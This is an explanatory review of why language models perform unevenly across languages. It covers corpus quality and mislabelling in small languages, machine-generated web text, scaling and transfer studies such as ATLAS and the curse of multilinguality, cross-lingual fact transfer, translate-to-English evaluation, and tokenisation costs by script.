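*Quality at a Glance*, a large manual audit published by Kreutzer and colleagues in 2022, showed how bad multilingual corpora could be. According to *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a study of text in the northern Italian language Lombard, they read 100 random samples from each of 205 corpora in five well-known public datasets, using categories simple enough for people who didn't speak the language to apply. Text in the wrong language, poor sentences and a lack of usable text were most common in the corpora of smaller languages. In a collection of English sentences paired with Lombard translations, only 12% of the pairs were correct. A later check of Lombard samples from three datasets put the figure at 12.8%.

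Newer corpora are better, but not in every language. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 random pages in each of three languages. They then added a filter that keeps a page only if it contains a word that is common in the language and rare in all others, or if its web address suggests the language.

| Language | Pages in the right language before the filter | After the filter | Genuine pages that the filter kept |
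|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 98% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The filter nearly solved the problem for Bavarian but barely reduced it for Moroccan Arabic, which GlotLID's training text represents poorly. FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more than the 570 million it lists for Swahili. If the audit's results hold for the whole corpus, only about 100,000 of the 2.4 million Moroccan pages are really in Moroccan Arabic. The corpus also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, a language that people stopped writing around 1500. Pages under that label average about 6,000 words, against fewer than 500 for Swahili, so most of that text is probably not Middle High German. Published word counts for small languages may therefore be much too high.

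Text in larger languages is more often labelled correctly. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another multilingual corpus, the label is correct for 94% of the text segments labelled Russian, 86% of those labelled Czech and 95% of those labelled Bengali. Language-identification software made these checks too, so they are less reliable than a human reader's. Bengali's figure is probably high partly because few other languages use its alphabet.

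Slovak has plenty of text, but it is very similar to Czech, a larger language. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave an AI agent tools for searching the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 and asked it to look for systematic faults. A native speaker then judged samples of what it found, without knowing where each document came from. The speaker confirmed that some pages labelled Slovak were in Czech, but these made up well under 1% of the corpus. Penedo and colleagues had not applied their extra word filters to Slovak, because they used them only for languages where more than 10% of pages looked wrong.

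For some languages, researchers have had no agreed body of text against which to check a model's training data. Somali has about 25 million speakers, but it had no public training corpus of its own until *SomaliWeb v1* (2026). Before that, it appeared only in larger collections covering a hundred or more languages.

### Text that machines wrote

The largest fault in the Slovak corpus was a set of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on free web-hosting addresses. They made up 5.3% of the documents but, because they were long, 12.3% of the words. Almost none appeared before 2022, but they made up 39% of the Slovak pages in one crawl from early 2023. The speaker rated 74% of a sample of these pages as defective, compared with 8% of documents drawn at random. The pages had passed FineWeb2's filters, and most would have passed stricter ones, because their text was not broken in the ways the filters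 measure.

Šuppa and colleagues also illustrate how hard machine translation is to spot. The agent suspected that the pages on another group of sites were machine-translated, but the speaker found only one of 14 sampled documents defective. The speaker was judging whether each page was in Slovak and useful, so a fluent translation would have passed. The pages may still be machine-translated, but the result suggests that they do little harm to a model's grammar.

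Translated text can have other faults even when the grammar is good. *The world's best AI models operate in English* (Hult, 2025) reports a Georgia Tech study in which models trained on Arabic text still showed Western assumptions, such as mentioning alcoholic drinks in Islamic religious settings. The researchers found that much of the Arabic web text in the training data was machine-translated from English. Such pages add to the count of Arabic words but describe the life of English speakers. This is consistent with Romanou and colleagues' finding that even the leading models did worst on exam questions about facts recorded mainly in local sources.

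Translation models may also invent a word when the other language has no equivalent, Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Hult, so a corpus can contain words no speaker uses. Cantonese has 85 million speakers, but Jacky Chan, whose company built a Cantonese model, described the available text as a library full of typos and bad translations. His company still uses AI to produce extra training text because it has nothing better, and compares the long-term risk to photocopying a photocopy.

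Machine-generated text affects small languages more than large ones, because small languages have less genuine text to dilute it. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is an old example. Its Wikipedia is one of the largest, with about six million articles, but a program called Lsjbot produced nearly all of them, mostly stubs about places and species. A count of Wikipedia pages, which Joshi and colleagues used to measure raw text, would rank Cebuano among the best-supplied languages, but it is not among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2.

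### Do scores follow the amount of text?

Roughly speaking, languages with more text on the web get better translations. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and a language's share of Common Crawl, the strongest relation in the literature. The share is on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 0.01% to 0.1% is associated with about as much improvement as an increase from 1% to 10%. The amount of text therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality between their 30 languages. However, the sample ranged from English to languages with very little web text, and correlations are higher in samples that include such extremes.

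Massoud and Ahmadi found a weaker correlation of 0.49, but they counted the corpora that include a language, which is a cruder measure than the amount of text in them. Mislabelled text also weakens any such correlation. If a corpus seems to contain twenty-five times as much Moroccan Arabic as it really does, a model that handles Moroccan Arabic poorly will seem to have failed despite having plenty of text to learn from. Text volume could therefore matter more for the smallest languages than the published correlations suggest.

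GPT-4's 2023 scores on the translated MMLU exam give an idea of the size of the effect. FineWeb2 should give a fair picture of what was on the web, though it is not the corpus OpenAI used.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 262 | 83.7% |
| Latvian | 5.4 | 80.9% |
| Swahili | 0.57 | 78.5% |
| Welsh | 0.52 | 77.5% |

The less text a language has, the lower its score. But German has 500 times as much text as Welsh and scores only 6 points higher, a little over 2 points for each tenfold difference in text. In the strongest current models, the penalty for having less text has nearly disappeared on this kind of test. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Swahili as in Spanish, which has more than 400 times as much text.

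All the languages in the table use the Latin alphabet, and the pattern doesn't hold outside it. Amharic, the main language of government in Ethiopia, has its own script and 0.24 billion words in FineWeb2, a bit less than half as many as Swahili. At 2 points per tenfold cut, it should have scored about a point below Swahili. But on the 2024 science test, GPT-4 scored close to its English level in Swahili and close to guessing in Amharic. The test was different, and a model may need some minimum amount of text before it can do anything at all, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the amount of text. GPT-4o, about a year newer, got most of the Amharic questions right. The amount of Amharic on the web can't have grown much in that time, so OpenAI must have changed something else, such as the tokeniser, the training method or the share of the available Amharic that it used.

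Models do better in Nepali than you would expect from the amount of text available. Nepali has about a quarter as much text as Bengali, but Phi4, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B all scored higher in Nepali on the MMLU-ProX exam, if only by 2 points or less. Nepali is related to Hindi and shares its script, so models may carry over some of what they learned from Hindi's much larger corpus.

### What the correlations mix together

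Languages with little text tend to be spoken in poorer countries. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the World Bank's atlas of development, note that the non-English languages of high-income countries have substantial datasets, while those of poorer countries mostly do not. High-income countries also had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. Ranking languages by their speakers' access to computing power would therefore give a similar order to ranking them by amount of text.

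The effect of scarce text is also hard to separate from the effect of script. There is little Telugu text to train on, and many tokenisers also break Telugu words into very small pieces. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 uses about ten tokens for an average Telugu word, against 1.4 for an English one. If Llama 3 does badly in Telugu, the cause could be the shortage of text, the tokeniser or both.

Research attention is the hardest of these factors to separate from text, because it changes the text itself. Penedo and colleagues tuned FineWeb2 on nine languages and needed reliable tests in each. Of the 197 tests they tried, only 84 were usable, and most languages had none. They therefore checked cleaning rules against results in languages that researchers had already studied, while software set the rules for the rest by formula. Peppin and colleagues add that the people who build datasets come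 mostly from a few countries, which further influences which languages get attention.

The usual statistical way to isolate the effect of text is to compare languages that are alike in wealth, script and research attention but differ in how much text they have, but there are too few of them. Icelandic is useful because it has little text but belongs to a rich country and uses the Latin alphabet. Vietnamese has a great deal of text for a middle-income country. A few dozen such cases might allow a proper test, but most languages with both reliable scores and reliable word counts are ones with plenty of text.

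### Experiments on the text itself

Experiments avoid the problem by changing only the text. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.46 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens in a single language, using the same design and tokeniser and varying only how the text was cleaned. On their combined score, 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Text used for training | Arabic | French | Chinese |
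|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by language only | 21.7 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Duplicates also removed | 22.1 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| Junk also filtered out | 24.2 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Some pages then repeated | 25.2 | 23.6 | 24.3 |

Pages that appear a few times on the web tend to be better than pages that appear once or thousands of times, so in the last step the team repeated the first kind more often. The full process added 3.5 to 5 points in each language. This is good evidence that the quality of text affects what a model learns, since nothing else changed. But removing duplicates alone did almost nothing, and these three languages have plenty of text. A small language may not have enough text left after the same filters, which on average removed between a quarter and a half of it.

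The Swahili experiment is closer to the case of a small language. The model trained on everything labelled Swahili scored 8.8, and the one trained on the most reliable 30% scored 11.6. The team trained only one model for each cut-off, and the Turkish scores rose and fell by more than a point with no clear pattern, so some of the Swahili gain may be luck. If most of it is real, the model learned more from a smaller amount of actual Swahili than from a larger amount of text that was often mislabelled.

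Experiments on quantity mostly vary the mix of languages in a corpus of fixed size. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mixtures of German, English, French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and estimated how much each language's text improved the model's predictions in every other. For all six, text in the same language helped most. This is direct evidence that a model needs text in the language it will be used in, although text in a similar language can replace some of it. But all six languages have billions of words of text, and the models in this comparison had at most 243 million parameters, so the experiment can't show how much better a model would work in a language like Telugu if it had ten times as much Telugu text.

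## Does sharing a model with English help small languages or hold them back?

Most small languages have too little text to train a large model of their own, so developers train one model on many languages at once. This also costs far less than building and running a separate model for each language. Most of the text is usually English, and researchers disagree about whether the English makes a model better or worse at a language such as Telugu.

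It can do both, because the languages share one set of parameters. A model that has learned from English how to add two numbers, or how news reports usually begin, doesn't have to learn it again from a handful of Telugu examples. Spanish text likewise teaches it a good deal about Portuguese word order. This reuse is called transfer. But the number of parameters is fixed, so languages can also interfere with each other. When most of the text is in English, training on it can overwrite what the model learned from a rare Telugu passage, and two languages with different grammars may need different values for the same parameters.

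*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) gives an early example. In four of six languages, models trained on only that language were better at picking out the names in a text than XLM, a multilingual model.

### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They trained models of the same size on 7, 15 and up to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially in low-resource languages. After that, performance fell in all languages, and average accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7. A wider model trained on 30 languages caught up with the 7-language one, but a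 100-language model still lagged behind, even though it was wider again.

This result seems to come from competition for parameters, and not just from each language getting fewer examples when languages are added and the length of training stays the same. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022) gave every language the same number of examples however many languages there were. Performance still fell in models that shared all their parameters, but it held steady, and in some languages rose, in models that also had a small set of parameters for each language.

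In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured the help or harm from adding other languages as an equivalent amount of text in the target language. They trained 1,989 models on one language each, covering 252 languages, with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. From these results they drew a curve for each language showing how quality rises with the amount of text. They then trained 8,454 more models on a target language plus equal amounts of text in ten other languages, and used the curves to find how much text in the target language alone would have given the same quality. The table shows their results for the largest of three model sizes, with added languages similar to the target.

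| The language's own text | Text added from ten similar languages | Equivalent change in the language's own text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 33% more |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 22% more |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 63% less |

Text from other languages helps the smallest languages, but much less per token than text in the language itself. A hundred million tokens of similar languages helped about as much as 330,000 tokens of the target language, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. Dissimilar languages helped less (22%, compared with 33% for similar ones). Similarity in syntax between the added languages and the target mattered most, accounting for 24.2% of the variation in the results. Adding geography and shared vocabulary raised that only to 26.4%.

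The harm in the last row of the table applies to some poorly served languages as well as to English. Telugu, for example, has about 3 billion tokens in FineWeb2, so it would count as high-resource in this study. But the models were very small, with at most about 45 million parameters, and the harm shrank as they grew. In the smallest models, the harm in the last row was equivalent to losing 88% of the language's text. Chang and colleagues also gave the ten added languages equal shares, which is very different from a corpus that is mostly English.

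### ATLAS: pricing each added language

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied larger models. They ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using MADLAD-400, a corpus of Common Crawl text in more than 400 languages. They tested the models in 48 of these. Their aim was a formula that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so that lower is better:

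loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the effective amount of training data. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from the experiments. Earlier formulas for English have the same form. The new part is how ATLAS counts *D*, for which it adds up three things:

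*D* = own text + (*τ*₁ × text in helper language 1 + *τ*₂ × text in helper language 2 + …) + *τ*(other) × all remaining text

Each weight *τ* measures how much a token in another language helps the target language. The formula worked best when the helpers were the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target in the training mixtures, rather than the languages most closely related to it.

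The formula also discounts repeated text, which matters a great deal to a language that has little. Suppose that training uses *D* tokens of a language for which only *U* different tokens exist. Up to *U*, every token counts in full. Beyond that, the text counts as

*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) ÷ λ]

where λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. With a λ of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the discount works out as follows.

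| Passes over the same text | Worth this many passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 |

With this λ the total can never exceed three, however long training goes on. In an invented example, a language has 3 billion tokens of text and a developer trains on them ten times, so the 30 billion tokens count as about 9 billion. Three helper languages add 20 billion tokens at a weight of 0.1, worth 2 billion, and everything else adds 100 billion tokens at a weight of 0.01, worth 1 billion. The model learns the language about as well as if it had read 12 billion fresh tokens of it.

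The ATLAS formula accounted for 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures that the team had not used to fit it, compared with 70% for the best earlier formula. Without separate terms for helper languages, ATLAS accounted for only 66%, so loss depends on which languages a model learns alongside the target, not just on the total amount of text.

Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The learning curves were nearly parallel, with more text and more parameters bringing similar gains in all six languages. Hindi and Swahili diverged only towards the end, after their models had used all the available text and begun training on it again. The corpus had 770 million tokens of Swahili and 2.8 trillion of English.

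Models trained on all the languages together needed more computing to reach a given quality. The increase was largest for English, which suggests that English helps the other languages more than they help it.

To see which languages help which, ATLAS compared models of 2 billion parameters trained on equal parts of two languages with models trained on one. Each pair got a transfer score, which is zero if the two-language model needed as much text in the target language as the one-language model, positive if it needed less, and negative if it needed more. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a model needed about 12% more text in the target language when the other language used the same script and about 20% more when it used a different one. So when ATLAS finds "more transfer" between languages with the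 same script, it mostly means less interference. Some close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, did help one another.

Help between languages was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. Urdu and Pashto scored clearly negative with every other language in the comparison.

This last result is weaker than it looks. The team measured transfer directly only among ten large languages and estimated the other scores from how a multilingual model changed when its training continued in one language. The estimates were good where the team could check them, but it could check only pairs of large languages. *Interference Matrix* (2025), which measured interference directly by training small two-language models across 83 languages, found several earlier shortcuts for estimating it unreliable. The scores also describe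 a model already trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, and Urdu has far less fresh text than that. Longpre and colleagues note that transfer scores are higher earlier in training. That would explain how the smallest languages could benefit from sharing a model in Chang and colleagues' experiments while most pairs in ATLAS interfered.

ATLAS also estimates the effect of adding languages, using models trained on 4 to 50 languages and a version of the formula that includes the number of languages. Covering four times as many languages with no loss of quality takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That requires about 3.8 times as much computing, so sharing saves very little computing. But each language then needs 32% less text, which is a substantial gain for a language that is short of text. This part of the study ignored repetition and gave every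 language an equal share of the text, so the estimate probably suits Polish better than Yoruba.

The penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, and enlarging the model reduced it more than adding text did. For pairs that interfered with each other, such as English and Chinese, the score was closer to zero in larger models. Commercial models can be far larger than ATLAS's biggest, so competition for parameters is probably a smaller problem for them than for small offline models like those that failed in Hausa.

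### Can better training lift the curse?

Some researchers doubt that the curse is inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) studies the internal space where a model represents words and sentences as lists of numbers. It proves that the capacity of this space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 50 languages to 100 takes no more extra room than going from 5 to 10. The curse still appeared when the researchers trained real models, and its size depended on the data, the computing and how they tested it.

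*ÜberWeb* (2026) cleaned and selected text separately for each of thirteen languages and concluded that many reported losses come from poor text and badly chosen mixtures, which developers can fix. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on this text did as well across languages as strong public models that had used 4 to 10 times as much computing. However, the team was evaluating its own corpus, and the results show only that better text can make up for interference between languages, not that the interference has gone. The study also covered only thirteen of the hundreds of languages in a web crawl.

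Another approach is to use a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of parameters, so different languages could in principle use different blocks. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) builds on ATLAS to study whether this reduces the resources needed to add languages, and warns that some languages can do poorly even when average performance is good.

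### Facts that stay in one language

Speakers of small languages care more about getting correct answers than about a model's loss. Sharing a model with English would help them most if the model could use what it learned in English when answering in their language.

Early evidence suggested that models trained mostly on English work through English internally, even when handling other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2, a Meta model whose corpus was 89.7% English. A model passes its input through a stack of layers and normally converts its internal numbers into a prediction of the next word only after the last one. The researchers applied this conversion after every layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. When the model was prompted to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers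 favoured the English "flower", and the Chinese character took over only near the end. The pattern was similar for German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because so much of the training text is English. This is a more cautious explanation than saying that the model translates everything into English, processes it there, and translates back. Under either explanation, a fact learned in English should be available for answering a question in Arabic.

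Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, so that they knew exactly how often each one appeared in a model's training text. One was about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They scattered the facts through English and Arabic training text, some in one language and some in both, up to 1,000 times each, and then asked multiple-choice questions about them. For each model, they estimated how much accuracy rose with one more mention of a fact in the language of the question, and how much it rose with one more mention in the other language. The second figure divided by the first measures how well facts carry over between languages, and 100% would mean that the language of a mention makes no difference.

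In an English–Arabic model of 360 million parameters, a mention of a fact in one language helped only 0.9% as much as a mention in the other, so it took about 110 mentions to match one. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in an English–Arabic model of 7 billion parameters. The small English–Arabic model did predict English text slightly better than a model trained only on its English half. So something carries over from one language to another in training, but apparently not facts.

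A model can fail to share facts between languages even when they don't differ in grammar or culture. In another experiment, both "languages" were English, but the second copy used a separate set of tokens, so the word "dog" had a different number in each. The model learned both copies equally well but shared no facts between them, even at 7 billion parameters. When the team forced matching words to share half of their internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

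The researchers then replaced each Arabic word with the number of an English word of the same meaning, keeping Arabic word order and grammar. The ratio rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change in Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters had no effect, so a token's meaning matters and not its spelling. This evidence on the language gap is unusually clean because the team changed one thing at a time. However, most of the barrier remains unexplained, since 12.6% is still far below 100%. The models were also small, with only two languages in each.

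The same happens with real facts in Persian. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed particular facts from the Persian text used to continue a model's training, then tested the model on those facts in Persian. The model could use only a small fraction of what it had learned in English, mostly facts about subjects that English text mentions often. On subjects that English text seldom mentions, it did little better than chance.

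Bigger models have a milder form of the problem. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, on questions about local matters that probably appear in only one or a few languages of the training text, such as a question in English about a Serbian monastery. After they accounted for each model's ability, the difficulty of each country's questions, and how well the model read the question's language, the remaining differences were mainly due to script. Models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question's language shared a script with the language the fact came from. Once the analysis included script, sharing a language family made no measurable difference, and neither did asking in the fact's own language.

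Names seem to be part of the trouble. A Spanish name usually keeps its spelling in Indonesian, but in Hindi or Arabic it is respelled, sometimes in several ways. When Bandarkar and colleagues started the models' reasoning with the key name in its original language, Qwen3-235B's score on questions that crossed scripts rose from 26.0% to 28.6%, while its score on the others stayed at about 33%. So the model had learned some answers that it failed to retrieve without the hint. But the hint closed well under half of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the test itself, because a translator spelling a rare name in another script may produce a form that nobody uses.

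All five models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. When such a model answers in Telugu, it does something close to translating into English and back.

### Translating the question into English

If a model is better in English, why not translate the question first? The result depends on both the model and the translator.

For *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), professional translators put three English tests into African languages: sentence comparison like XNLI, school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Each model answered the questions in the African languages, then again after NLLB, Meta's open translation program, had translated them back into English. The figures are average percentages over 16 African languages, next to each model's score on the English originals.

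| Model | African language | Machine-translated into English | English originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 25.6 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 46.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 48.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 49.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.6 | 86.9 |

Translating the questions with NLLB raised the three weaker models' scores by 11 to 20 points. Llama's score on the mathematics test rose from 24.6% to 45.6%. School mathematics needs few facts about the world, so Llama already had the skill but could not apply it to questions in Hausa or Zulu. GPT-4o and Gemini lost 9 points, because they handled the African languages better than NLLB could translate them. All five models scored between 45% and 50% with translation, compared with 26% to 59% in the original languages, because the quality of the translation now limited their scores. Even in French, which NLLB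 handles far better, translation lowered GPT-4o's score on the knowledge questions by 7 points.

These are models from 2024, but newer tests show the same split. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model that received the correct evidence judged 18% of Romanian claims correctly, compared with 51% after translation into English and 80% on English originals. Translation helped a Qwen model much less, raising its accuracy from 34% to 43%. Romanian uses the Latin alphabet, so script can't fully explain the gap.

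According to *No One Fits All* (2026), translating text before giving it to a model helps mainly with low-resource languages, even though these get the worst translations. Speakers of these languages must choose between a bad translation and a model that barely understands the original. Models that reason in English involve a similar trade-off, but users don't get to choose. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that reasoning in English usually gives better answers, but that mistranslation causes 77% of its errors on school mathematics in low-resource languages, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. Both figures are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, judged which errors were due to translation.

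Translating questions into English hurts models' performance most when the questions depend on local life. On *CulturALL* (2026), a set of tasks in 14 languages that depend on local culture, models scored 8.08% lower with the English versions than with the originals. Romanou and colleagues also found that the leading models answer real exam questions better in the original language.

### Is English the best help a small language gets?

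Defenders of multilingual models can accept all this and still argue that small languages have no better option. For Wolof, for example, the alternative to a mostly English model is usually a very weak model or none.

ATLAS supports the view that sharing a model with English helps small languages. English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. A multilingual model given further training in one language also beats a model trained on that language from scratch, until training passes 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Hardly any small language has that much text. IrokoBench also supports this view, since Llama and Gemma did better when questions were translated into English, drawing on ability they had gained almost entirely from English.

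But being among the five best helpers is only a ranking, and in ATLAS even a language's best helper could have a negative score. Each pair also had equal amounts of text in its two languages. So the experiments show that some English can help a small language, but not whether English should outnumber Bengali by something like 67 to 1, the ratio Roy and Roy estimate.

Developers can choose how much of each language a model trains on. Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to the amount of its text raised to a power, α. A language with a thousandth as much text as English is sampled a thousandth as often when α is 1, and about an eighth as often when α is 0.3. Results were better in English and French at higher values of α and in Swahili and Urdu at lower values. The average was best at about 0.3.

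Lowering α soon stops helping, however, because the small language has so little text. At 0.3, the model in this example reads each sentence of the small language about 125 times as often as each English one. If it reads the English once, ATLAS's discount, with the same illustrative λ of 0.5, makes those 125 passes worth only three. Further improvement has to come from new text in the language or from what the model learns in other languages.

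## Are some languages harder for models, or does the way text is cut up make them so?

Scarce text and competition from English do not explain all the differences in performance between languages. GPT-4 did far worse in Amharic than in Swahili, although the two have broadly similar amounts of web text. One possible reason is that Amharic grammar is harder for a model to learn. Another is that Amharic has its own script, which tokenisers tend to break into very small pieces. If that is the cause, developers could change the tokeniser.

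### Does rich word-building make a language hard?

English expresses most of its grammar through word order and separate small words, while Turkish expresses much of its grammar through word endings. For example, *evlerimizden* means "from our houses" and consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). Linguists call these changes of ending inflection, and call languages with many inflected forms morphologically rich.

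Some languages may be intrinsically harder for models because their words take more forms, so each form appears less often. An English noun has two common forms, such as *house* and *houses*, and both appear many times even in a modest corpus. A Turkish noun has dozens of forms, most of them rare, so a model has to learn how the endings combine from far fewer repetitions of each form. If this is right, Turkish would stay harder than English even with the same amount of text.

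To compare difficulty across languages, researchers usually measure surprisal. A language model gives a probability, *p*, to whatever comes next in a text, and the surprisal is −log₂ *p*, in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3. The total for a whole text measures how hard it is for the model to predict. Totals are comparable only if the texts have the same content, so most of these studies use translations.

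Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, did this for 21 languages. They used two older kinds of model, one that counts short sequences and an early type of neural network. With both, the same information was harder to predict in some languages than in others, and the researchers identified complex inflection as a cause. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, the effect largely disappeared. That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the endings from *evlerimizden* also deletes the information that English keeps in *from* and *our*. The text would get easier to predict whether or not endings are hard to learn.

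The same group then tried a much larger sample. For *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues used Bible translations to cover 69 languages from 13 families. Many Bibles lack some verses, so the team estimated difficulty with a formula that tolerates gaps:

expected bits for a sentence = *n* × e^*d*

Here *n* is the amount of information in the sentence, which is the same in every translation, and *d* is the difficulty of the language. A language with a *d* of 0.1 needs about 10.5% more bits than one with a *d* of 0. The link with inflection did not reappear this time. A much cruder statistic, the number of distinct words in a language's text, predicted difficulty better than descriptions of its grammar did. This does not rule out word-building as a cause, because a language with many endings will also have many distinct words. The study also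 found that translated text was no easier to predict than text originally written in the language, which removed one worry about the method.

Neither study separated the effect of the language from the effect of how the software cut up the text. Park and colleagues (2021) did, by training models on the same text, again Bible translations, cut in different ways. Under ordinary byte-pair encoding, morphologically rich languages had higher surprisal. When the tokeniser cut words nearer to their meaningful parts, as in *ev-ler-imiz-den*, the models did better and the disadvantage of these languages shrank. Shani and colleagues report, for example, that languages with many case endings lost part of their disadvantage.

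Arnett and Bergen (2025) confirmed that models do worse in languages that string endings together, such as Turkish, and tested three explanations. They found no evidence that it mattered whether tokens lined up with the meaningful parts of words, and some evidence that it mattered how well the tokeniser compressed the language overall. The gap shrank most when the models for each group of languages had equal amounts of training text after adjusting for the byte premium, which is the number of bytes a language needs to store the same content, relative to English. If a language has a byte premium of 2, a fair match for 100 megabytes of English is 200 megabytes of that language. They concluded that a language's type of word-building does not make it harder for a model.

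Two careful studies suggest that intrinsic difficulty is not the cause, but they disagree about what is. If Park and colleagues are right, developers should build tokenisers that respect grammar. If Arnett and Bergen are right, doing so would help little, and developers should instead make sure that each language gets enough text, measured properly.

Shani and colleagues survey these experiments and many others, and conclude that the gaps between languages rarely come from the languages themselves. They report that gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how finely the tokeniser cuts the text, how many bytes the script needs, and how much content the model sees in training. They also draw on research on people. Children reliably learn whatever language they grow up with, although particular constructions come earlier in some languages than in others. Spoken languages also carry information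 at nearly the same rate, because people tend to speak more slowly in languages whose syllables carry more information. These facts make a general ranking of languages from easy to hard implausible. They are weaker evidence about models, which start from written text without the speech, surroundings and conversation that children have.

Shani and colleagues report that the gap shrinks, not that it disappears, and their survey gives no overall figure for how much remains. They acknowledge substantial limits, including that most of their evidence comes from existing models and standard test sets, which under-represent the languages with the least text. Those languages also tend to have unsettled spelling, which could cause difficulties that do not arise in French or Turkish. The survey also notes that the architectures and tests it covers are largely centred on English, and that measures such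 as surprisal reflect spelling and word-building as well as how learnable a language is.

### Bytes: the cost of a script

Computers store text as bytes, and nearly all of them use an encoding called UTF-8 to decide which bytes stand for which character. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese character or a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

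| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | peace | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese | 和平 | 2 | 6 |
| Arabic | سلام | 4 | 8 |
| Hindi | शांति | 5 | 15 |

Hindi has the largest byte premium because UTF-8 stores vowel signs separately. A reader sees two units in शांति, but the computer stores two consonants and three attached signs, at three bytes each. Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but a Chinese writer needs fewer of them. The byte premium therefore depends on both the bytes per character and the number of characters the language needs for the same content. It also affects languages with simple grammar, which is a reason to treat it separately from word-building.

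A high byte premium does not necessarily hurt a model. If the tokeniser had a single token for शांति, the model would receive that token instead of the word's 15 bytes. Whether the tokeniser has one depends on how its developers built the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use.

### How byte-pair encoding shares out a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding starts with a list of small pieces and a body of text. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, joins them, adds the result to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a set size. For example, an invented text might contain 19 English words (*the* ten times, *then* six times, *hen* three times) and four Swahili words (*watu*, "people", and *mtu*, "person", twice each). The starting pieces are single letters.

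| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 19 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 16 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 6 | then |
| 4 | t + u | 4 | tu |

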